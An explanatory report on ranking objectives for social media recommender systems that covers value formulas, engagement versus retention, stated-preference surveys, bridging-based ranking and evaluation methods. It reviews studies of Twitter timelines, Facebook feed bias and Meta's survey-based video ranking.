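# Alternatives to engagement as the ranking objective of recommender systems: diversity, reflective preference and bridging

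## How feeds are ranked and how a new objective is tested

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. Social media feeds, video services, news apps and online shops use recommender systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. A system's *ranking objective* is the quantity it is designed to maximise when it orders items. On most large platforms, that objective is mainly predicted *engagement*, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time an item is likely to get from that person.

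Engagement is easy to record and carries information about what people like, but it is ambiguous. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that people comment both on posts they enjoy and on posts they can't stand. People can also like a post while scrolling without thinking about it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of what to optimize instead as a design problem. Three candidates are informational diversity, reflective preference and bridging. None has replaced engagement in a major feed, but the last two are in use. Facebook now adjusts its video ranking using predicted survey answers, and X uses a bridging algorithm to select Community Notes, which are short user-written notes that add context to posts.

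### From a pile of posts to an ordered feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated on 24 June 2026, explains how Facebook ranks posts from the friends, pages and groups that a user follows. The system first gathers all of these posts, except any that break Facebook's rules. A lightweight model then narrows them to about 500. Other models predict how the user would respond to each one, and the system combines these predictions into a single relevance score per post. The posts appear in order of score, with some mixing to avoid showing several videos in a row.

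Feeds that recommend posts from strangers are harder to narrow down at first because there are so many posts to choose from. For Explore, Instagram's discovery page, Meta (2023) describes a funnel that begins with billions of items. Two neural networks do much of the early filtering. One turns the user into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each item. Engineers train them together so that the two lists are close when the user is likely to engage with the item. The system then finds candidates by looking up the items whose lists are closest to the user's. A light model ranks thousands of these candidates, and a slower, more accurate model ranks the best 100 again.

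Engagement therefore shapes the feed well before the final ordering. Changing only the last step reorders a shortlist that engagement models have already selected, and posts that would have done well on the new objective may not be on that shortlist.

The predictions are mostly about behaviour. In a longer account of the Facebook feed, Meta mentions over 100 prediction models, including models of actions such as commenting, sharing and watching a video. One model predicts whether the user would call the post "worth your time" in a survey. X published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation for the May 2026 update lists fifteen actions that one model predicts for every post, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author or reporting the post.

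### The value formula

Fifteen probabilities do not put posts in order. For that the platform needs one number per post, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum, the *value formula*:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight that reflects how much the platform values the action. Unwelcome actions get negative weights. X lowers a post's score for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, and Instagram's Explore does the same for a predicted tap on "see less".

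In this example, a feed has two posts to rank for a user: a quarrel about a referee's decision and a guide to fixing a bicycle brake. The numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Referee quarrel | Brake guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| P(comment) | 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| P(hide) | −10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| **Score without survey term** | | **0.32** | **0.25** |
| P(user would say "worth my time") | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
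| **Score with survey term** | | **0.47** | **0.55** |

The quarrel ranks first initially because comments carry a high weight. When the predicted survey answer is added to the formula, the guide ranks above the quarrel, even though none of the predictions about the user's behaviour have changed.

The posts swap places only if the survey weight is above roughly 0.23. At 0.2 the quarrel still ranks higher, with a score of 0.38 against 0.37. The predictions also have to differ between posts. If the model gave every post a 50 per cent chance of a good survey answer, the term would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged. So an outsider learns very little from knowing only that a platform "uses surveys in ranking".

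Meta describes an automated search for setting the weights in Explore, which tries out settings on live users and sometimes takes more than a month to settle on values. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score instead of using an explicit sum, but Moehring and colleagues explain that staff still have to decide in advance how much each kind of behaviour counts.

Platforms make final adjustments after scoring. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed. Explore can remove or demote potentially harmful items, and Facebook inserts recommended posts and then advertisements. *Reranking* means changing the order of items after the platform's own system has selected them, and outside researchers can do it too.

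### Engagement is a means to retention

Engagement is a person's response to a single item, such as a click on a headline, while *retention* is whether and how often that person comes back to the service over days or months. Companies commonly track retention as the number of daily active users.

Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care most about retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to increase it. They still rank by engagement because nobody can observe how much one post contributed to a user's return next month. That has to be inferred from experiments, whereas a click is recorded immediately for a particular post. Engagement also works tolerably well as a proxy for retention, since engagement-ranked feeds have kept more users than chronological ones in company experiments.

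Clicks and likes are still a stand-in for whether users come back. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, calls these signals too noisy and sparse to capture whether a recommendation supports a return visit, and proposes asking users whether they intend to return. The distinction matters for alternative ranking objectives because a company might accept a feed that loses clicks but keeps its users, and would be much harder to persuade if the feed lost users.

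*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with staff from seven platforms, separates four meanings of "the platform maximises engagement". The phrase can refer to the goals of the whole company, such as daily users or revenue. It can also refer to team goals, which a company checks over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not get the new features. The third meaning concerns the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, typically after a test of one to two weeks, and the fourth concerns the terms in the value formula. A company can sincerely pursue retention as its overall goal while basing launch decisions on clicks, because two weeks is a short time in which to see users leave.

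### Three alternatives and three ways to use them

*Informational diversity* is the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints in what a user sees. Anyone measuring it has to specify which of these they mean, since ten newspapers may all carry the same view. Diversity is a property of a list rather than a single article, so a formula that scores posts one at a time can't easily account for it. X's model, for instance, scores each post without reference to the others, so X has to apply its rule against repeated authors afterwards.

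*Reflective preference* is what a user would endorse after thinking about it. Nobody can record that directly, so researchers and platforms mostly use *stated preferences*, which are what users say they want to see rather than what they click or watch. Stated preferences are an imperfect measure because users may put no more thought into answering a pop-up question than into liking a post. The common tool for collecting them is the *item-level survey*, a question about one specific post or video. Few users ever see one, so a model learns from the available answers to predict what everyone else would have said. The survey term in the worked example is one such prediction.

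*Bridging-based ranking* favours items that groups who usually disagree both approve of, or that are likely to build trust between them. *Bridging Systems* (2023) states the goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. Platforms cannot measure this directly from their logs, so designers mostly measure approval instead. The simplest version, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), scores an item by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other approve of a post, it scores 30. A post with 60 and 55 per cent approval scores 55 and ranks higher, even though its average approval is lower. Community Notes uses a more complex model that does not require sorting users into groups, as *Birdwatch* (2022) explains.

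How much any of these alternatives changes a feed depends on how it is used. It can be the whole objective, so that the feed ranks posts only by, say, cross-group approval. It can also be one term among many in the value formula, where its effect depends heavily on its weight. *Bridging Systems* notes that the "same" recommender could be strongly bridging or extremely polarising depending on one setting. Or it can be a filter, which determines which posts are eligible while something else ranks them. Facebook already uses its recommendation guidelines this way. Content that goes against them never enters the pool for ranking, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, also updated in June 2026. A filter can keep posts out, but it cannot lift a worthwhile post that engagement has ranked 400th.

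### What each kind of test can show

The test that takes the fewest resources is *offline evaluation*. Researchers hide part of a log of past behaviour, train a model on the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden part. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70 per cent of published recommender studies rely on this method. But the log records reactions only to what the old system showed.

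Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) examine how much this distorts the results in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked 97 model configurations on film ratings in the usual way, then again using much fuller judgements from 51 users, who had marked how much they wanted to watch each film in a pool. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement reached only 0.29 for picking ten films that users were very interested in, and 0.43 for lists of a hundred. Two of the strongest models on the fuller judgements ranked 38th and 40th under the standard design that produced the 0.43.

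Offline tests can predict some live outcomes. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) found offline measures that lined up with live clicks and sales at the online retailer OTTO. But clicks and sales are much the same kind of outcome as those already recorded in the log. For a new objective, an offline test can show that a model predicts survey answers accurately, but it cannot show how people will behave once their feed is different.

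*Simulation* goes further by building the platform itself. In some simulations the users are software following assumed rules, so the results hold only as far as the assumptions do. In others, volunteers scroll through a mock social network where researchers control every post, which helps them detect small effects. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that participants may see unfamiliar kinds of posts, lack the usual social signals and behave differently because they know they are being watched.

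Piccardi and colleagues favour the *browser-extension experiment*. Volunteers install a program that intercepts their feed before it reaches the screen, scores the posts and displays them in a new order. People see their own real feeds, and the platform doesn't have to cooperate. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the feed lets researchers attribute later differences between the groups to the ranking. In their study on X, with 1,256 participants, the extension delayed the first load by about three seconds, and only 24 people mentioned noticing it.

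The extension normally has access only to posts that the platform has already selected, though, so it can easily demote bad posts but can promote good ones only if the feed contains some. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post from the organisers of one large extension experiment, adds that their extension could not change feeds in phone apps, where most social media use happens, and that a few thousand altered feeds give journalists and politicians no reason to write differently. For these reasons, the organisers expect a real rollout to have larger effects. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to game the new score.

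An *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two versions of a service on live users, removes several of these limits. The platform can change every stage of the pipeline, including on phones, and can measure retention directly. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta tested a survey-based model for Facebook's short videos on more than ten million users. But an ordinary A/B test measures viewers and misses how creators respond. The company also decides what to test, how long to test it and what to publish, so Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep some users out of ranking changes for at least twelve months and to release the aggregate results.

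### Reading the results

Platforms record clicks and visits automatically, but measuring attitudes requires a survey. Researchers usually measure hostility between political camps with the *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. This gap is a common measure of *affective polarization*, the dislike of the opposing side relative to one's own.

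Studies often report effects in *standard deviations* so that results on different scales can be compared. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Researchers subtract the control group's average from the average of the group with the new feed, then divide the result by the standard deviation. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of 2.5 degrees.

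Cunningham and colleagues report from their workshop that changes to ranking seldom move attitudes such as polarization or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a simple two-group comparison needs about 400 people per group. For an effect of 0.05, it needs about 6,300. Surveying people before the experiment as well as after it reduces the number needed, but a study of a few hundred people that finds "no effect" has usually ruled out only larger effects.

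Researchers who measure many outcomes risk mistaking chance results for real effects. If they test twenty outcomes at a 5 per cent threshold, they will find one apparent effect on average even if the new feed does nothing. The standard safeguard is *preregistration*, in which researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before seeing the results. Readers can then tell which effects the researchers predicted and which they noticed afterwards. An unplanned finding may still be true, but it needs a second experiment more than a predicted one does.

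## Ranking by what users say they value: the Twitter timeline audit

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices are evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can click mindlessly, so a recommender that predicts clicks may not identify their preferences.

Most people never answer a survey about most of what they see, which limits how far a recommender can rely on asking users what they value. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer what users value from their behaviour, which requires a theory of how the behaviour differs from the values.

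### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as having an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that has longer-term aims and would like to stop at some point. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host who sees the empty bowl and refills it may be making things worse.

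In the model, the user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is what the reflective self would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

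A session begins with items that the reflective self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding the two parts together gives:

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

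session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected net utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
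| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Every increase in moreishness from 0 to 0.9 would look like a success in an A/B test that measures session length. Over that range, sessions nearly triple while the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. At a slightly higher level, the user quits altogether, and the company would have had no warning from its session data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero.

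Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.89 because the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, the average session again reaches nine items, but the user's net utility is 18, compared with 6 for the moreish feed with sessions of the same length. A company that records only session length can't tell these two feeds apart.

In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading them. Engagement is still a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

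Whether a remedy helps also depends on the content. Suppose the platform above replaces one item in ten with a break reminder that has no value and no pull. With p at 0.9, the average session falls from 14 items to about 9, and net utility rises from 1 to about 4. With p at 0.1, the same reminders would lower net utility from 9.9 to 8.4, because they interrupt someone who was already in control. These theoretical results show that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how far they have diverged on any actual service.

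### Recovering value from behaviour

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits carry information that session length lacks. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build a method on this in *System-2 Recommenders*. They accept that people also open apps on impulse, and they separate the two motives by how long a session continues to affect return visits. A clickbait session might bring someone back soon afterwards and then have no further effect, whereas a useful session should keep raising the chance of a return visit for much longer.

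Their formula for how often a user visits at a given moment is:

visit rate = μ + Σ [a β₁ e^(−β₁s) + b β₂ e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the user's base rate, and the sum runs over all past sessions. For each session, s is the time since it happened, a is its impulsive pull and b is its utility to the user. β₁ sets how quickly the impulsive effect fades, and β₂ does the same for the effect of utility. β₁ is larger, so the impulsive effect fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one unit of time, the impulsive effect has dropped to under 2 per cent of its starting strength, and the effect of utility to 37 per cent. Visits long after a session are therefore better evidence of b than of a.

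The method uses the pattern of a user's visits to estimate two profiles, one of what hooks the user and one of what benefits them. The recommender then ranks items only by how well they match the second profile.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will determine both profiles. One condition is that the two effects fade at different speeds. Another is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. That is a strong assumption, because ordinary feeds are continually updated using recent visits.

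The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behave exactly as the formula assumes. For these users it achieved the highest possible utility, while engagement ranking achieved only about half as much when the two profiles conflicted even slightly. One test used about a million sessions for a single simulated user. A person who opens an app ten times a day would need roughly 280 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from people with similar habits, which the method allows.

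The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone keeps coming back whether or not the visits benefit them. This omission matters for companies that treat retention as proof of value. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions so moreish that people return on impulse alone.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, start from explicit feedback, which users rarely give. Twitter (now X) let people press "See less often" on a notification that recommended a tweet. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button, which they call the *anchor*, on a notification they value. Whether the user valued a notification cannot be observed directly, so the model treats it as a *latent variable* and estimates its probability from everything the user did.

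The model needs an estimate of how people treat notifications they don't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that users valued none of these and half of the ones an algorithm had picked. Suppose people clicked on 20 per cent of the random notifications and 40 per cent of the algorithm's (invented figures). The click rate is then 20 per cent for notifications they don't value and must be 60 per cent for those they do, because an equal mix of the two averages 40. The anchor is used to extend this reasoning to other behaviour. If people who reply to a tweet hardly ever press "See less often", the model treats a reply as a sign of value.

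Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted the model to three days of notification data. It starts from a 50 per cent chance that the user valued a notification. A click raises this to 65 per cent, following a link in the tweet raises it to 84 per cent, and replying raises it to 93 per cent. An earlier version wrongly lowered the chance to 32 per cent after a click, because people often open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. The researchers had to build this habit into the model.

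The figure for replies looks too high, because people also reply in anger. Someone who enjoys an online quarrel, or can't resist one, has little reason to press "See less often", so the anchor could miss the kind of engagement that most worries critics. The researchers reasonably don't judge their measure by engagement figures, since they set out to measure something else. Their main evidence is that the ordering of behaviours looks sensible. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further check.

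### Asking people about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used survey answers directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This reverse-chronological list was the baseline because it reflects the user's choice of accounts without predicting engagement.

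On average, two or three tweets appeared in both lists. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered the same questions about each. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. To measure stated preference, participants answered yes, indifferent or no when asked whether they "want to be shown tweets like" this one when they use Twitter. People could take part up to four times, and there were 1,730 usable surveys in total.

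| Outcome | Chronological average | Engagement average | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

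Engagement ranking made timelines angrier and more hostile than the users' choice of accounts alone would have. In political tweets, it increased expressed anger by 0.75 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered all 26 outcomes, and the significant results held up after a correction for testing so many. The overall pattern was the same when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, labeled the tweets.

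With engagement ranking, readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that companies keep the algorithms that bring people back.

In the raw averages, engagement ranking added about three hostile tweets per hundred. That's hard to notice in one sitting, but someone who reads a hundred tweets a day would see over a thousand more of them in a year. The fall in stated preference for political tweets was small in absolute terms, and people still wanted most of the political tweets in both lists. It is more telling that users rated engagement-ranked tweets only slightly higher overall, and the political ones lower, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service.

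The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and about three-quarters leaned left. They reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, so the audit can't show whether their attitudes changed in the longer term. The algorithm also influences the chronological list, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors may have learned to write what it promotes.

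### The same tweets in a different order

The researchers then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets became the *stated-preference timeline*, with ties broken at random. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the new timeline, so it shows which tweets the rule would select from a small pool but not how people would respond to such a feed.

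Compared with engagement ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The score measures only whether a reader wants a tweet. A left-leaning reader may well say "no" to a tweet that insults the left and "yes" to an equally nasty one about the right, so the insult to the right stays in the timeline. The researchers found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement timelines in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

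The small pool may have made this worse. Engagement ranking had chosen about half of the tweets, and readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties between tweets with the same score by putting those without hostility to the opposing side first. This timeline had much less hostile content than both the engagement and chronological timelines, and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

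The tie-break could have such a large effect because ties were common. An average score of about 0.5 is only possible if at least half of the answers were "yes". In a typical pool of around eighteen different tweets, nine or more would therefore tie for the top score, and chance often decided which of them made the final ten. So the variant could remove a lot of hostility without overruling anyone's answer.

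A platform would find this harder to copy. Its models predict survey answers as probabilities, such as 0.61 for one post and 0.60 for another, so exact ties would be rare. The company would have to decide how much predicted preference to give up for less hostility, and it couldn't determine that from users' answers about individual posts.

### Why Facebook users' answers pointed the other way

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found that using stated preferences would reduce favouritism towards people's own group. They start from psychological research showing that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm trained on quick clicks should therefore pick up biases that users wouldn't endorse if they stopped to think.

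The researchers first tested this with a task in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. They attached names at random to real reviews, so a name could suggest the recommender's race and gender but was unrelated to the film. Some participants had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, while others had fifteen minutes. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. A second experiment with 753 white men found no significant favouritism in either condition. Even so, in both experiments, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices favoured own-group recommendations more than one trained on the unhurried choices.

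The researchers then studied Facebook itself. Over video calls, 662 users in the United States shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see posts from people, using the first 60 items in their feed and a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. A study of 200 users in India, with groups defined by religion, found a gap of 1.11 places.

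For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. People of the user's own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts Facebook showed, and 59.9 per cent of the ten posts the user had most recently interacted with. Ranking by stated preference would have given these users more posts from friends of other races.

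For comparison, the researchers examined Facebook's friend suggestions, "People You May Know", and detected no own-group bias. This fits their theory, because users said they thought more carefully about whom to befriend than about which posts to engage with. However, the two systems differ in many other ways.

The conflict with the Twitter audit arises partly because the two studies define "own group" differently. Agan and colleagues classified posts by who wrote them, and wanting to see a friend's holiday photos needn't depend on the friend's race. In the Twitter audit the groups were political, and a reader could dislike a tweet because of its content. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking them to think about it won't remove it.

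People may also have been more careful about how they came across when rating Facebook posts, because an interviewer was watching. Agan and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. They never told participants that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They also argue that a wish to look unprejudiced should have distorted the friend-suggestion results too. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because users rated how familiar they were with the suggested people, which is less sensitive than whether they wanted to see someone's posts.

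If the deliberate-preference explanation is right, ranking by survey answers can correct a bias that users would disown but will preserve one they endorse. Reducing political one-sidedness in feeds would then require an objective that goes beyond the individual user's wishes.

### Is a survey answer a considered judgement?

The Twitter survey left little time for the thinking that a reflective preference requires. It took about half an hour and asked at least ten questions about each of roughly twenty tweets, so respondents had around nine seconds per answer. That is probably still more thought than most people give a tweet while scrolling. The questions about anger and hostility may also have made respondents notice things they would otherwise have missed. Fatigue could have made them less attentive, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

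The film experiment suggests a way to find out how much this matters. Researchers could randomly give some people more time to answer survey questions about posts, or ask them again a day later, and see whether their answers change. If the slower answers were similar, platforms could rely on quick surveys with more confidence. If they differed, a model trained on quick answers would have some of the same problems as one trained on clicks.

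Agan and colleagues propose using a small set of survey answers to correct behavioural data. A platform would ask some users how much they wanted certain posts, compare their answers with their clicks, and train a model to predict when clicks don't match what users want. It could then adjust the scores of posts that nobody had rated. Without survey answers, it could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as sharing an article after reading it. But slower behaviour doesn't always reflect better judgement, since people can put a lot of thought into a spiteful comment.

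Surveys about single posts also don't measure what people want from the feed as a whole. Someone might be happy to see any one of ten angry political posts but not want a feed with all ten. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) instead lets people control a recommender through natural language, so a user could ask for less political anger overall without rejecting posts one by one. Such a request is still a stated preference, and the user may change their mind after seeing the resulting feed.

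There is also no independent record of users' real preferences against which to check any of these methods. Kleinberg and colleagues define the user's real preferences as what the reflective self wants, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain. A platform that ranks by survey answers has to make a similar choice when it writes the question, because "Did you enjoy this?", "Was this worth your time?" and "Do you want more like this?" could each lead to a different top post.

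## Survey answers in Facebook's video ranking

Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. In January 2026, Meta described how it uses a model trained on these answers, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, to adjust the order of videos for all users.

Facebook had previously inferred people's interests using rules based on their past engagement. The engineers who built UTIS warn, in an abstract for ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, that such rules easily create a feedback loop. If the system shows someone more videos on a topic, the person will probably watch some of them, and the rule counts that as further evidence of interest.

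### From an answer to a boost

Each day, the system picks some viewing sessions at random and shows the question in the feed, which brings in thousands of answers. Respondents may not be typical, so Meta weights their answers. If light users are half of all viewers but only a quarter of respondents, counting each light user's answer twice and each heavy user's as two-thirds restores the balance. But weighting corrects only for differences that Meta can record. If people who are fed up with Facebook skip the survey more often than equally active people who like it, the weighted results will still be too favourable.

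The engineers then reduce the five-point answers to two categories, match or no match. Even thousands of answers a day are very few compared with the behavioural data. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report the same imbalance at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and under 2 per cent of those questions get a response, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

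Meta trains a small extra layer on top of its large ranking model, which requires far fewer survey answers than training a new ranker. The layer takes the large model's predictions as inputs, along with information about the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a "match" answer. It might learn, for instance, that a long predicted watch time is weak evidence of interest when the user is unlikely to like or share the video. But the layer still depends heavily on behavioural predictions, so it may be poor at distinguishing between videos that people watch in the same way but value differently.

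The layer outputs the probability that the user would say the video matches their interests, which becomes another input to the value formula. Videos with a high probability get what Meta calls a modest boost, and those with a low probability move down. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process to revise each user's interest profile and find more candidate videos that fit it.

Li and colleagues use survey answers to train the ranker itself. During training, a separate branch learns from the answers, and the main model learns to score videos that people found satisfying above those they didn't. Only the main model runs when the app ranks videos, so the final formula contains no survey term.

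Facebook's ranking still relies mostly on behaviour. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions, such as how long someone will watch and whether they will hide the video. None is a prediction of how someone would answer a survey. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show that Meta has dropped UTIS, but its omission of survey answers is consistent with the description of the boost as modest.

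### What Meta's test found

Meta compared UTIS with the old rules by checking both against survey answers. *Precision* is the share of videos flagged as matches that users agreed with. *Recall* is the share of true matches that the method found. Meta published the percentages below, and the approximate counts follow from them.

| | Old rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
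| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| True matches per 1,000 rated videos | 390 | 390 |
| Videos flagged as matches | 370 | 410 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 260 |

UTIS finds about 80 more matches per 1,000 videos than the old rules and wrongly flags fewer videos. Only about 39 per cent of the rated videos were matches, so labelling every video "no match" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. UTIS is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the videos it flags still don't match the user's interests.

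In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

The better ratings confirm that the model's predictions hold for live users. They are weaker evidence that people are better off, because Meta trained the model to improve answers to this same question. The engagement increase is also hard to interpret, since Meta doesn't define "total user engagement" or give a margin of error. The increase is far larger than the gains at Kuaishou, where Li and colleagues ran a seven-day test in two settings. Watch time rose by 0.56 and 0.46 per cent, and "satisfied" answers by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent.

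Engagement and ratings rose together, so the launch doesn't show how much engagement Facebook would give up for better survey answers.

### Three questions compared

A different team at Meta investigated which question a platform should ask. For their paper on Retentive Relevance, Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed viewers of a personalised video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked three questions separately:

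- *Intent to return*: how likely the person was to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers call this measure Retentive Relevance.
- *Worth your time*: "Was this video worth your time?"
- *Interest matching*: the same question that Facebook uses for UTIS.

Each question appeared directly after a video, with a thumbnail as a reminder. The researchers included videos that people had skipped. Kuaishou largely leaves these out because it asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

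Answers to the three questions overlapped but were not interchangeable. Intent to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching, where 1 is a perfect match. The October 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues gave margins of error of 0.71 to 0.75 for the first and 0.66 to 0.70 for the second, which excluded the estimates themselves. The version published at the ICWSM conference in May 2026 corrects the margins to 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60.

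The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, that day's behaviour, details of the video and the person's age group. They added the answers to one survey question at a time and measured how much the predictions improved.

| Survey answer added | Number of answers | Accuracy | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
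|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Intent to return | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Interest matching | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The question about intent to return improved both measures significantly, and neither of the other questions did. It helped most for people with little history on the platform, for whom the baseline was only moderately better than chance.

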